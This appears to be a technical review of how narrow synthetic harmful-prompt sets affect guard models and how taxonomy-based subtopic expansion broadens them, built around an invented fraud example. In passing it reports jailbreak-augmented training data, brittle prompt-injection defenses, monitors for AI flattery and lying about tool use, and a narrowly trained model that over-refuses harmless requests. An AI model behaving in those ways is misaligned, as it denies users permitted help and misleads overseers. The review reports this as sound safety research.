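A developer can test an embedding model before relying on it. People collect pairs of fraud prompts, some about the same subtype and some about different subtypes, and the developer checks how often a same-subtype pair has a higher similarity than a different-subtype pair. Guessing would give 50%. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran this test on answers to open-ended requests, using a language model's labels for the ideas, the median over 15 requests was 73%. At that level, more than a quarter of the comparisons are wrong, so a modest difference between two sets' diversity scores may come from the embedding model rather than the prompts.

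## How narrow safety prompt sets are, and what that does to trained models

The fraud example so far, in which five subtypes take up 90% of the prompts, is invented. Researchers who sorted real sets of harmful prompts also found heavy skew, although most of their categories were broader than types of fraud. Fewer researchers have tested whether such skew harms a model trained on the prompts, and their results are mixed.

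### Audits of published prompt sets

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared ten sets of harmful prompts that other groups had published to test language models. The sets used incompatible lists of categories, so the team merged the lists and split broad categories like "Illegal Activities" into finer ones, such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then assigned each prompt to a category. When it chose "Others", four of the researchers read the prompt and decided whether to change the list. They repeated this process until all four were satisfied, and ended with 44 categories.

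The ten sets together held roughly three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. System intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were also common, while prompts about animal-related crimes and breaches of personal data were scarce. The team wanted only ten prompts per class, but many classes had fewer than that after the team removed duplicates and poor prompts. They wrote new prompts to fill the gaps, and only 26 of the final 440 are identical to a prompt in the older sets.

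These sets include both model-written and human-written prompts. AdvBench came from an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open model, and MaliciousInstruct came from ChatGPT. People wrote the prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, while Do-Not-Answer contains GPT-4 drafts that people edited. The pooled counts therefore can't show whether models produce more skew than human writers do.

Most of the skew Xie and colleagues found is between harm categories, such as fraud and self-harm. Some is within the older, coarser categories, such as illegal activities, where few prompts concern crimes against animals. But their 44 classes group all fraud, scams and deception together, so the audit doesn't show how prompts are split between invoice fraud and payroll fraud.

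In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that at a similarity threshold of 0.85 only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, against nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of maths problems, while 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicates, against 3.5% of its own maths sample. AdvBench, which was written by a model, is far more repetitive than the handwritten HarmBench, as mode collapse would predict. But this compares only two datasets, and they differ in other ways. Xie and colleagues list no safety categories for AdvBench, while HarmBench has seven. They also note that every AdvBench prompt is a command, and a shared sentence form raises similarity whatever the subject.

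Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, came closer to counting subtypes. They used GPT-4o to draw up a list of 100 malicious intents within 14 broad domains, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to sort prompts into them. The domain of non-violent crimes, for example, has 13 intents, including fraud, forgery, theft and insider trading. They report the entropy of each set's mix. With natural logarithms, the entropy of 100 types can't exceed 4.6, and every reported figure is above 5, so the figures must be in bits. Raising 2 to each one gives the effective number of intents:

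| Prompt set | Where the prompts come from | Entropy (bits) | Effective number, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Existing sets and uncensored models | 5.08 | 34 |
| AART | Automatic generation | 5.19 | 37 |
| SafeRLHF | Automatic generation from examples | 5.25 | 38 |
| WildBreak | Automatic generation from existing sets | 5.49 | 45 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 5.51 | 46 |
| WildChat | Real users of ChatGPT | 5.56 | 47 |
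| TRIDENT-Core | An uncensored model playing invented characters | 6.21 | 74 |

Three of the four older automatic sets were narrower than the two that people wrote, and the fourth was about as broad. The broadest set, TRIDENT-Core, is also model-written, so models can write broad sets. But Wu and colleagues built both TRIDENT-Core and the list of intents used to measure breadth, and someone else's list might show smaller differences between the sets. Their list again has only one entry for fraud.

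A set can also become narrower after the prompts are written. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training a model to refuse harmful political requests, using refusals that the model writes itself. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce a usable refusal for 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the pool, and the pipeline silently dropped them. These were presumably the prompts the model was worst at refusing, and so the ones it most needed to train on. A revised procedure cut the failures to 79.

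### What a guard learns from the wording

Three claims support the idea that narrow data harms the trained model: the model learns surface features of the wording, it misses subtypes absent from its training data, and broader data would fix both faults. Each can be true without the others.

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) examined the wording of the largely synthetic data behind WildGuard, a guard model from 2024. The safe prompts are typically questions, such as how to beat a difficult level in a video game, while the harmful prompts tend to be commands. A guard model can therefore classify most of these examples correctly by their sentence form, without identifying what the user wants.

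To find the words that give the labels away, they scored each word $w$ for each label $y$ (safe or harmful) by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The score is high for words that are common and appear mostly under one label. In an invented example, half of 1,000 prompts are harmful. "How" appears in 400 prompts, of which 360 are safe, so its score for the safe label is 0.36 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.21. "Invoice" appears in only 20 prompts, all harmful, so its score for the harmful label is 0.02 × ln(1/0.5), or 0.014. "Invoice" is the more reliable clue, but "how" helps classify far more of the training examples. In WildGuard's data, question words and the question mark ranked among the strongest signs of a safe prompt.

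They then gave WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, strings of words typical of harmful prompts, in no meaningful order. Both guards generally called more of these strings harmful as they grew longer, which didn't happen with random words. Other tests shifted verdicts toward harmless, and NemoGuard's shifted much more than WildGuard's. The guards were therefore reacting partly to vocabulary.

The effect on ordinary prompts is harder to judge. WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 98.4% on XSTest, which includes many harmless questions containing alarming words. XSTest's safe prompts use much the same vocabulary as WildGuard's safe training prompts. Precision was 39.9% on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts contain more of the words that WildGuard associates with harm. But four of the five other guards also scored below 53% on OR-Bench, so some of the drop comes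 from the benchmark. Precision also depends on the share of a test's prompts that are harmful, regardless of wording.

XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does not rely heavily on sentence form. Its harmful prompts contain even more of the words WildGuard associates with safety than its safe prompts do. A guard that only counted those words would miss nearly all the harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

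Training data seems to affect how often a guard raises false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the same small guard on different datasets. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset, and 40% after training on AEGIS2.0. WildGuard's training data also contains harmless questions with violent words, so the guard may have benefited from familiar content as well as familiar wording.

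Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran the guard on the shuffled version to estimate how much of its verdict came from vocabulary alone, and subtracted some of that estimate from the original verdict. At full strength, the correction for harmful-sounding words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, from 93.6% to 86.3%. The correction for safe-sounding words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. They recommend more varied training data but did not train a guard on it.

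*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more severe failure in linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed tell-tale words from the harmful prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives about 0.5. Losing a useful clue would only have reduced the probes to guessing, but they usually ranked the edited harmful prompts as safer than the harmless ones, so the editing probably also introduced a misleading clue. In a small pilot, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made the probes more robust.

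Those pairs suggest a way to address phrasing collapse that takes less work than rewriting all the harmful prompts. A command is a clue to harm only if harmless prompts are rarely commands. If a generator writes every fraud prompt as "Write a...", the developer could add harmless prompts that open the same way, and the opening would no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. IBM's template for harmless look-alikes uses a question about tennis as its example, which may steer the generator towards questions and recreate the pattern in WildGuard's data.

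### Harms missing from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu ran a direct test of unseen harms. They picked four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, removed every training example of them, and compared the resulting guard with one trained on the full set. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100:

| Topic | Topic in the training data | Topic removed |
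|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard trained without any examples labelled as fraud detected fraud almost as well as the guard trained with them. This is a harder test than training on prompts from a collapsed generator, because a guard trained only on invoice fraud has at least had examples of one kind of fraud before it is tested on payroll fraud. The result gives reason to doubt that missing subtypes always matter.

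Copyright is the exception, and F1 makes the drop look smaller than it probably was. If each topic's test prompts were all unsafe, as the labelling scheme suggests, precision is always 100% and recall can be calculated from F1. On that assumption, the guard's recall on copyright fell from about 77% to 45%. The guard can easily recognise violence from other violent or criminal requests, but a request for the text of a novel looks harmless unless training has taught it otherwise. The guard also had help with disinformation, because a related topic about harm from misinformation stayed in the training set. Removing four topics also made the training set smaller, so a lack of data may explain part of the fall for copyright.

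This suggests that the types of fraud a guard might miss are those that don't sound like fraud. A guard trained only on requests about romance scams, which mention deceiving someone, could easily miss a request about payroll fraud, which might read like an ordinary question from an accounts department.

Training an assistant to refuse a narrow set of prompts can make it refuse too broadly. *Safety for Whom?* trained its model on harmful political prompts alone. In the strongest version, the rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything that sounded sensitive, and according to the paper, the safety gain can't be separated from this over-refusal. Adding examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests reduced wrongful refusals on held-out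 requests from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of harmful held-out requests fell from 92% to 88%.

Harms that differ more from the training data are much harder to catch. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out several known kinds of failure. They tested the guards on seven of those kinds, including extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. At a threshold that rarely flagged safe conversations, the guards caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding detectors that check only whether a conversation looks unfamiliar raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than a guard with 20 times as many parameters achieved. Most of the seven are failures by the assistant rather than harmful requests, and they are further from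 ordinary safety data than payroll fraud is from invoice fraud.

Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, also suggests that topic matters. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defended models' accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics outside the data used to train the defence.

Poor performance on one harm doesn't prove that the training set lacked examples of it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a group of guard models against Instagram's rules and reports an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech but only 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. The paper suggests that developers had under-represented some risks. But identity misrepresentation may just be harder to recognise from a single message, and a guard trained on thousands of good examples might still struggle with it.

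### Training on broader data

Developers often take it for granted that broad coverage is valuable. *STAR-1* (2025), which describes a small safety dataset for reasoning models, makes diversity of harm categories its first criterion for choosing data. It justifies this with earlier research on how models generalise to new tasks, not with a comparison of narrow and broad safety sets.

Wu and colleagues did make such a comparison. They used the uncensored model behind TRIDENT-Core to write scenarios for each of the 14 domains, invent characters to fit them, and write prompts each character might send. A guard model removed harmless prompts, and a filter removed prompts that overlapped too much in wording. The researchers then made a second set, TRIDENT-Edge, by applying a range of jailbreak techniques to the same prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on TRIDENT-Edge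 and on each of the six older sets, using 3,000 prompts from each so that dataset size couldn't explain the results.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers to several test sets from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Training on TRIDENT-Edge lowered the average harm score by about 14% compared with the best of the older sets (the paper gives both 14.29% and 13.89%) and the share of answers scored 5 by 20%. But TRIDENT-Edge differed from the older sets in its vocabulary, mix of intents and evasion techniques, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the mix of intents contributed.

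The older sets allow a rough check. Four of them had no answers to train on, so Wu and colleagues generated answers for those four with their own pipeline, which removes one difference between them. The table gives the average harm score on three of the tests, where lower is safer:

| Training set | Effective number of intents | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
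| None | — | 2.29 | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| AttaQ | 34 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 2.27 |
| AART | 37 | 1.65 | 1.94 | 2.18 |
| WildBreak | 45 | 2.37 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| WildChat | 47 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 2.13 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | — | 1.64 | 1.86 | 1.77 |

AttaQ, the narrowest set, matched TRIDENT-Edge on HarmBench and beat it slightly on StrongREJECT. Both narrow sets did better than both broader ones on those two tests, but the order reversed on the Chinese test. Breadth of intent clearly isn't the main reason these sets' results differ. The tests may be part of the reason, because a training set's score doesn't suffer for gaps that the test shares. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are among the sets whose categories Xie and colleagues merged, and their audit found the pool as a whole heavily skewed.

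Wu and colleagues also varied one property at a time. To test wording, they trained models on three sets of 3,000 prompts: TRIDENT-Core, a version that a model had rewritten in simpler vocabulary while keeping each prompt's intent, and a selection of the TRIDENT-Core prompts most similar to each other. On HarmBench, the share of answers scored 5 was 19% for the untrained model, 13% after training on the original, 20% after the rewritten version and 18% after the selection. The original also did best on the other six tests. The comparison with the rewritten version is cleaner, because selecting similar prompts probably also narrows the range of intents. It is good evidence that phrasing collapse can waste training data, although simpler prompts may also be less realistic.

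Their test of intent was closer to the question of subtypes. One training set used only two of the 14 domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and the other drew on all 14. The researchers kept prompts to 20 to 50 tokens to hold wording roughly steady. Both sets made the model safer in every domain. Compared with the broad set, the narrow set made the model somewhat safer in its own two domains and less safe in the others. This trade-off would be expected if the two sets were the same size, because the broad set would have fewer examples of each harm, but the description of the test doesn't include their sizes. The test also compares whole domains, so it doesn't show what happens when a set covers fraud but omits payroll fraud.

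No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to hold the number of prompts fixed and vary only which subtypes of a harm category they cover. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which studies how to choose safety examples for fine-tuning, leaves subcategories within harm types to future work. The claim that mode collapse within a category weakens the trained model is therefore extrapolated from tests of prompt wording and of whole harm categories.

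A developer could run the missing experiment for fraud with three training sets of 1,000 prompts, all from the same generator and template and paired with the same harmless prompts. The first would have the skewed mix from the running example, the second would cover all 20 subtypes evenly, and the third would contain only the five common subtypes. People would write 50 test prompts for each subtype, and the developer would report false alarms as well as recall. If the guard trained on five subtypes caught payroll fraud as often as the guard trained evenly on all 20, broader coverage would have helped little. The evenly trained guard might also do worse on invoice fraud, since its training set would have 50 examples of it, compared with 180 in the skewed set. Fifty test prompts about payroll fraud are too few to reliably distinguish 80% recall from 90%, but the 15 rare subtypes together would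 supply 750, which is enough.

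## Splitting a category into subtopics, level by level

That experiment needs 1,000 fraud prompts spread evenly over 20 subtypes, and a generator asked only for "fraud" won't produce that spread. The developer can get it by first choosing the subtypes, then requesting prompts about each one by name. Models can help choose the subtypes, since they can usually list far more kinds of fraud than they cover when asked only for "fraud" prompts. In recursive subtopic expansion, the developer, or a model following the developer's instructions, splits the category into subtopics and repeatedly splits those into finer ones. The generator then writes prompts only for the finest subtopics.

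### The procedure

1. Choose one criterion for dividing the category. For fraud, it might be who loses the money.
2. List the possible answers, such as private individuals, businesses, banks and insurers, public bodies, and investors.
3. Look for overlaps, where one kind of fraud fits two entries, and gaps, where a kind of fraud fits none. Merge, redefine or add entries to fix them.
4. Treat each entry as a category and return to step 1, changing the criterion if another one divides it better.
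5. Stop when a branch reaches a set depth, or when another split wouldn't change what a guard model has to learn.
6. Give each leaf a quota of prompts, and name the whole path in each request to the generator, such as "fraud, against businesses, payroll fraud".

Two rounds of this could produce the 20 subtypes in the running example:

| Who loses the money | Leaves |
|---|---|
| Private individuals | Romance scams, fake charities, rental scams, lottery scams |
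| Businesses | Invoice fraud, payroll fraud, expense fraud, procurement fraud |
| Banks and insurers | Insurance fraud, loan fraud, card fraud, cheque fraud |
| Public bodies | Tax fraud, benefit fraud, pension fraud, grant fraud |
| Investors | Fake funds, false company accounts, pyramid schemes, property investment fraud |

Even this small tree needs step 3. Card fraud can cost either the cardholder or the bank money, and pension fraud can take money from a pensioner or the state, so the developer has to write down which cases belong in which entry. Academic fraud usually costs nobody any money, so it fits none of the five entries, although *The Safety Operator* counted it as fraud.

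Building the tree takes few model calls compared with writing the prompts. If each list takes three calls, the top list and the five lower ones take 18, while writing 1,000 prompts in batches of five takes 200.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TREESYNTH*, automate the whole procedure. Their system, TreeSynth, doesn't ask a model for a criterion directly. It has a model write ten varied examples of the category, then asks a model which single dimension best separates them, and sorts the examples by their values on that dimension. Another call adds values that the ten examples missed. In formal terms, the subspaces $s_i$ of a space $S$ should be exclusive and jointly complete:

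$$s_i \cap s_j = \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad \bigcup_i s_i = S$$

TreeSynth divides the data so that every possible item belongs to exactly one subspace. Some dimensions have too many values to list, such as the numbers in a maths problem. When a list exceeds ten values, TreeSynth makes one node for all of them and draws a value at random whenever it needs one. It then splits every node again in the same way, for three or four levels. A tree with ten branches at each of four levels has 10,000 leaves, and the generator writes ten items for each leaf.

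Wang and colleagues tested TreeSynth on maths, programming and social reasoning, with GPT-4o as the generator. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the items, where lower means more varied:

| Kind of item | Existing training set | Repeated requests without a tree | TreeSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Competition maths | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Programming | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
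| Social reasoning | — | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the requests without one ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes common outputs even more common. Average similarity is also a weak measure of coverage, as Su and colleagues found, and it can't show whether the subspaces were exclusive and complete. The training results are stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of school maths problems after training on TreeSynth's data and 55% after training on the data written without a tree. Qwen2.5 7B solved 86% and 83% respectively, and it scored the same with both datasets on one of the two programming tests. None of these tests concerned safety.

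### What a quota does to the effective number

A quota of 50 prompts per leaf would raise the effective number in the running example from 7.7 to 20, if the generator kept to its assigned leaf.

Developers who stop at the upper level get much less predictable results. Suppose a developer gives each of the five groups 200 prompts and lets the generator choose the subtypes. Before the quota, the five common subtypes, which are the four that target private individuals plus invoice fraud, each made up 18% of the prompts. The quota cuts private individuals from 72% of the prompts to 20%, and raises banks and insurers, public bodies, and investors from under 3% each to 20%. Within businesses, invoice fraud still far outnumbers the other three subtypes. The effective number of subtypes is 16.5.

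If the developer had instead divided fraud by a criterion that put one common subtype in each group, every group would already have 20% of the prompts, so the same quotas would change nothing.

| How the developer distributes 1,000 prompts | Effective number of subtypes |
|---|---|
| No quotas | 7.7 |
| 200 per group, one common subtype in each group | 7.7 |
| 200 per group, with the tree above | 16.5 |
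| 50 per leaf | 20 |
| 50 per leaf, but a fifth of the prompts for rare leaves turn out to be about common subtypes | 19 |
| About 83 per leaf, with eight subtypes missing from the tree | 12 |

A useful criterion therefore separates the subtypes that the generator produces often from those it rarely produces. A developer can find one by labelling a few hundred unguided prompts before building the tree. The table also suggests that checking the tree for missing subtypes matters more than checking that the generator follows each leaf, because omitting eight subtypes does far more harm than straying from one leaf in five.

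Quotas also move the repetition into the subtopics, where 50 prompts about payroll fraud may all describe the same scheme. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Simula, a system that builds several trees instead of one. For fraud, one tree might cover the subtype, another the writer's situation and a third the format. Simula picks a node from each tree, has a model turn the combination into a short scenario, and generates an item from the scenario. When it needs many items from one combination, scenarios written in separate calls become more and more alike. Simula therefore requests several scenarios in one call and keeps one at random, but the paper reports that this also works less well when each combination has to supply a very large number of items.

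They also tested how much depth contributes to training by training a small model on data generated from either the top level of each tree or all levels. Using all levels made the data more varied across the whole set, but it did no better than the top level alone on a law exam, and on school maths it slightly reduced the benefit of adding more data. Combining full depth with varied scenarios improved results on every dataset. A developer who builds a deep fraud tree but uses the same template for every leaf may therefore see little gain.

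### From 13 subcategories to 2,940

Developers' lists have grown much finer since 2024. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorted harmful requests into four broad categories and 13 subcategories for the guard model whose word cues Tasawong and colleagues later examined. Its training set includes 16,513 synthetic harmful requests written in direct form, an average of about 1,270 per subcategory, so nearly all the variety has to come from how the generation process fills each subcategory. Granite Guardian's three-level list, from the same year, reached 53 lowest-level topics. SAGE-RT, a 2024 system for generating safety data, expanded 32 subcategories into about 300 lowest-level topics.

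*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, describes a list of 2,940 subcategories under 46 written policies, which the developers call constitutions. Seventeen policies cover harmless subjects such as education and creative writing. The other 29 cover harmful subjects, one of which is fraud and social engineering. These 29 contain 2,416 subcategories, an average of 83 each, and some of those describe harmless requests that are close to the harmful ones.

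The developers generate prompts and count coverage by subcategory. Each subcategory has a target number of prompts, and the pipeline generates more for any that fall short. The deployed guard outputs one of 75 coarser labels rather than a subcategory, and an application reduces that label to safe or unsafe. When the guard fails a test, though, the developers can trace the failure to a subcategory and write more data for it.

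Dividing categories finely also helps with harmless look-alikes. It is easier to name an innocent counterpart for expense fraud, such as an auditor asking how companies detect it, than for fraud in general. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's list records the legitimate uses that people most easily confuse with it and the words the two share. The generator then writes a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one together. The list also specifies how to vary the form of a request, including whether it is direct or hypothetical and how much detail it asks for, so it addresses phrasing collapse as well as subtype collapse.

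The developers warn that a finer taxonomy can leave some subcategories with few examples, make the boundaries between harmful and harmless inconsistent, and make labels noisier. Their remedies are target counts and upsampling, explicit links to the harmless uses that are easily confused with harmful ones, and a model that judges each record against the policy. Upsampling usually means repeating examples, which gives a small subcategory more weight in training but adds no variety.

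Counting records per leaf can also make a set look more varied than it is. HaloGuard's corpus has about 428 records per subcategory, but its developers allow each subcategory up to eight records in each of 46 languages other than English, and those could be the same eight prompts translated 46 times. Coverage counts should therefore treat all versions of a prompt as one, as the developers already do when they divide records between training and testing.

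The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 90.9 over seven tests, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. This gap is weak evidence for the value of the 2,940 subcategories, because the rival guards also differ in their base models, data sources and harmless examples. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on two corpora of equal size, one generated from the 46 policies alone and the other from the subcategories.

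### Whether finer prompts find more failures

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two depths of the same tree, but for testing models instead of training them. The system builds a three-level taxonomy for a sensitive subject and writes test prompts from it. An ordinary language model drafts the two upper levels. Eleven researchers reviewed these levels, with three people judging each item, and agreed at least 90% of the time.

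The experts disagreed significantly at the third level, which made it impractical to have people check every new taxonomy. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-made examples covering safety policies and sensitive subjects in five languages. Given a second-level topic, the tuned model lists specific third-level terms. The average Jaccard similarity (shared terms divided by all distinct terms in the two lists) between its lists and the experts' was 0.70, up from 0.54 for the untuned model. In a blind review of 531 education and culture topics, people rated 88% of the tuned model's entries as accurate, compared with 60% for the untuned model.

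NodeSyn then searches for published research on each branch and extracts the countries and groups of people the research concerns. A template combines these details with the taxonomy path, and the generator writes the prompts.

For medical advice and for self-harm, the researchers compared four sets of prompts on four mainstream models, which they don't name. A language model judged the answers. An answer to a medical question failed if it came without any warning that the model is not a doctor. An answer about self-harm failed if it was harmful, or risky in some other way, such as leaving out sources of help. These are the average failure rates across the four models:

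| Subject | Written by people | Written by a model without a taxonomy | NodeSyn, two levels | NodeSyn, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 23.62% | 6.53% | 24.86% | 29.78% |
| Self-harm | 7.89% | 5.06% | 13.76% | 16.47% |

The third level raised the failure rate by 4.9 percentage points for medical advice (p = 0.0027) and by 2.7 points for self-harm (p = 0.0076). The rate rose for every model on both subjects, though by only 0.5 points for one model on self-harm. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats four models' answers to the same prompts as independent, but the consistent direction across models makes it unlikely that the increases are due to chance alone. The judge was also wrong in 60 of the 700 cases that people checked (8.6%), an error rate larger than either increase. These errors would mislead only if they were more common for prompts from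 one depth than from the other.

It is harder to say what the increase means. A set's overall failure rate, $F$, depends on the share $p_i$ of prompts about each subtype and on the model's failure rate $f_i$ for that subtype:

$$F = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

Better coverage changes the shares, and harder prompts change the failure rates within subtypes. Either can raise the total, and better coverage can even lower it. In these invented cases, a tested model fails on 10% of prompts about the common kinds of fraud, and its failure rate on the rare kinds varies:

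| Failure rate on rare subtypes | Total with the collapsed mix | Total with an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 9.2% | 4% |

In the last case, a developer who judged the sets by failures found would prefer the collapsed set, although it covers far less of fraud. Rashid and colleagues measured only failures, which they broke down by topic. They reported no diversity score for the prompts and no count of the topics each set covers.

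Harder prompts explain at least some of the increase. The third level adds specific terms to the request for the same second-level topics, without adding topics at the second level. The researchers also found that the NodeSyn prompts and the human-written ones were subtler than those written without a taxonomy, with the risk implied instead of stated. One independent guard model classified 56% of the three-level self-harm prompts as safe, compared with 14% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in the guard, but it could also be because some of the prompts were not harmful.

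The gap in failure rates between human-written prompts and those generated without a taxonomy shows that a prompt's source explains little by itself. For medical advice, the researchers told the generator to demand a diagnosis or drug recommendation explicitly and to try to get around the model's safety training. Such blunt prompts probably led the tested models to add a warning. These instructions may therefore explain the low failure rate of 6.53% as much as the lack of a taxonomy does.

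A developer could separate the two explanations using the labels that NodeSyn already attaches to each prompt. The number of third-level topics on which a model fails at least once would measure how much of the subject the test has explored. Comparing failure rates on the same topic, with and without the third-level terms in the prompt, would measure how those terms affect difficulty.

### When the list itself is narrow

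A language model that concentrates on five kinds of fraud when it writes prompts might also concentrate on them when it lists subtopics. Expansion would then only hide the collapse, because prompts spread evenly over 12 leaves look balanced when the developer measures them against those same leaves.

TreeSynth is vulnerable to this in its first step. Ten fraud prompts drawn independently from the running example would all come from the five common subtypes about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). If all ten were messages to private individuals, a model looking for the main difference among them might split them by type of message, and the resulting tree would never reach payroll fraud. Asking for ten varied prompts in a single call makes such a narrow sample less likely. The next step adds missing values, but only along the dimension already chosen.

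Simula builds each level of a subtopic tree in three stages. A model proposes subtopics for a node several times, then reviews the pooled proposals and adds, removes, merges or rewords entries. Finally, it writes a plan for the next level so that all branches are divided equally finely. To measure how much generated lists leave out, Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six made by experts and with trees generated from a single request. One expert tree, from 2020, classified harmful content online under four headings: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm, and exploitation.

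| Subject of the expert tree | Share of expert entries matched, single request | Share matched, Simula | Share of Simula's entries judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content online | 59% | 75% | 98% |
| Risks of language models | 47% | 87% | 100% |
| Logical fallacies | 46% | 73% | 92% |
| Chemical elements | 78% | 99% | 99% |
| Minerals | 44% | 76% | 34% |
| Classes of animals | 35% | 46% | 93% |

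The listing model misses some subtopics, but asking it repeatedly and then reviewing the answers recovers many of them. On harmful content, Simula still missed a quarter of the experts' entries. It also added about 86 valid new entries for every 100 of theirs, so its tree was larger but could not replace theirs. A model from the same family as the generator judged which entries matched and which were valid, so it may have been too lenient. The experts' tree also predates today's chatbots, so some of the new entries may cover harms the experts could not have included.

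Each additional level leaves out more of the category. If each list captured 90% of what belongs under it, two levels would cover 81% of the category and four levels 66%. When a branch is missing near the top, all the subtopics beneath it are missing too. People should therefore check the top lists most carefully, and these are short enough to read quickly. Fraud investigators could compare the five groups in the example with their own case files to find missing ones, such as academic fraud.

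Judging coverage with the same tree that guided the generation would be circular. Davidson and colleagues report that Simula's data covered more of Simula's trees than real datasets did, and take this as evidence that real data misses large areas. They note that this conclusion assumes the trees are comprehensive.

### Leaves that overlap or wander

Real kinds of fraud overlap more than TreeSynth's formula allows. Using false payslips to get a loan, for example, could belong under loans or payroll, and no rewording of the criterion will remove every such case.

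Overlap between leaves harms coverage less than a gap does. Suppose two of the 20 leaves describe the same fraud. That subtype would get 100 prompts instead of 50, the number of distinct subtypes would fall from 20 to 19, and the effective number would fall from 20 to 18.7. The larger problem is keeping track of weaknesses, because a developer who finds one in the first leaf may not realise that the second contains the same prompts. To find overlaps, the developer can remove the leaf names from the finished prompts and have a model sort them back into leaves. If half the prompts for one leaf end up in another, the developer should probably merge the two.

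Wandering out of the harm category is a more serious problem. Each split makes a leaf more specific, and a very specific leaf may no longer be harmful. "Insurance fraud" might split into kinds of claim, and each kind of claim into the documents it needs. A generator prompted with those documents could return ordinary questions about filling in a form. If the pipeline labels these questions harmful because of the branch they came from, the guard learns to flag ordinary questions about claim forms.

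NodeSyn's results show how hard it is to detect when prompts drift from what their category is meant to test. People who checked the prompts for relevance found that every medical prompt was at least implicitly about the subject, while 2% of the self-harm prompts were about mental health in general. Yet the topics that contributed most to the medical failures were malpractice liability and emergency medical protocols. A question about malpractice liability is largely legal, and an answer can reasonably leave out the warning that the model is not a doctor. Some of the extra failures at the third level may therefore come from prompts that had drifted in this way.

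Systems limit this by referring back to the upper levels. TreeSynth includes the values along the whole path in the description it sends to the generator, Simula shows the listing model a node's ancestors and siblings, and HaloGuard's judge compares each record with the written policy. These checks work only as far as people agree about what belongs in a category, and NodeSyn's experts stopped agreeing at the third level. A developer can use such disagreement as a stopping rule, treating a split as too fine when reviewers can no longer agree whether a leaf it produced is harmful.

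### Equal quotas and rare harms

If each leaf subtopic gets 50 prompts, a fraud that almost nobody attempts gets as many as one that happens every day. Under a fixed budget, this leaves fewer prompts for the common subtypes.

Quotas can also be unequal. A developer could give each of the 20 leaves a minimum of 25 prompts and distribute the other 500 by how often people are likely to make each kind of request. If the collapsed mix happened to match real misuse, each common subtype would have 115 prompts and each rare one about 28. The effective number of subtypes would be 15.8, twice that of the unguided output, and invoice fraud would still have almost two-thirds of its 180 examples.

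The proportions in the training set also don't have to match the proportions in use. HaloGuard's developers set a separate decision threshold for each label after training, using held-out data. If too many examples of a rare harm make a guard flag related subjects too often, raising the threshold can correct part of the problem. This works only for the labels the guard outputs, so with 75 labels and 2,940 subcategories, developers can't set a threshold for each subcategory.

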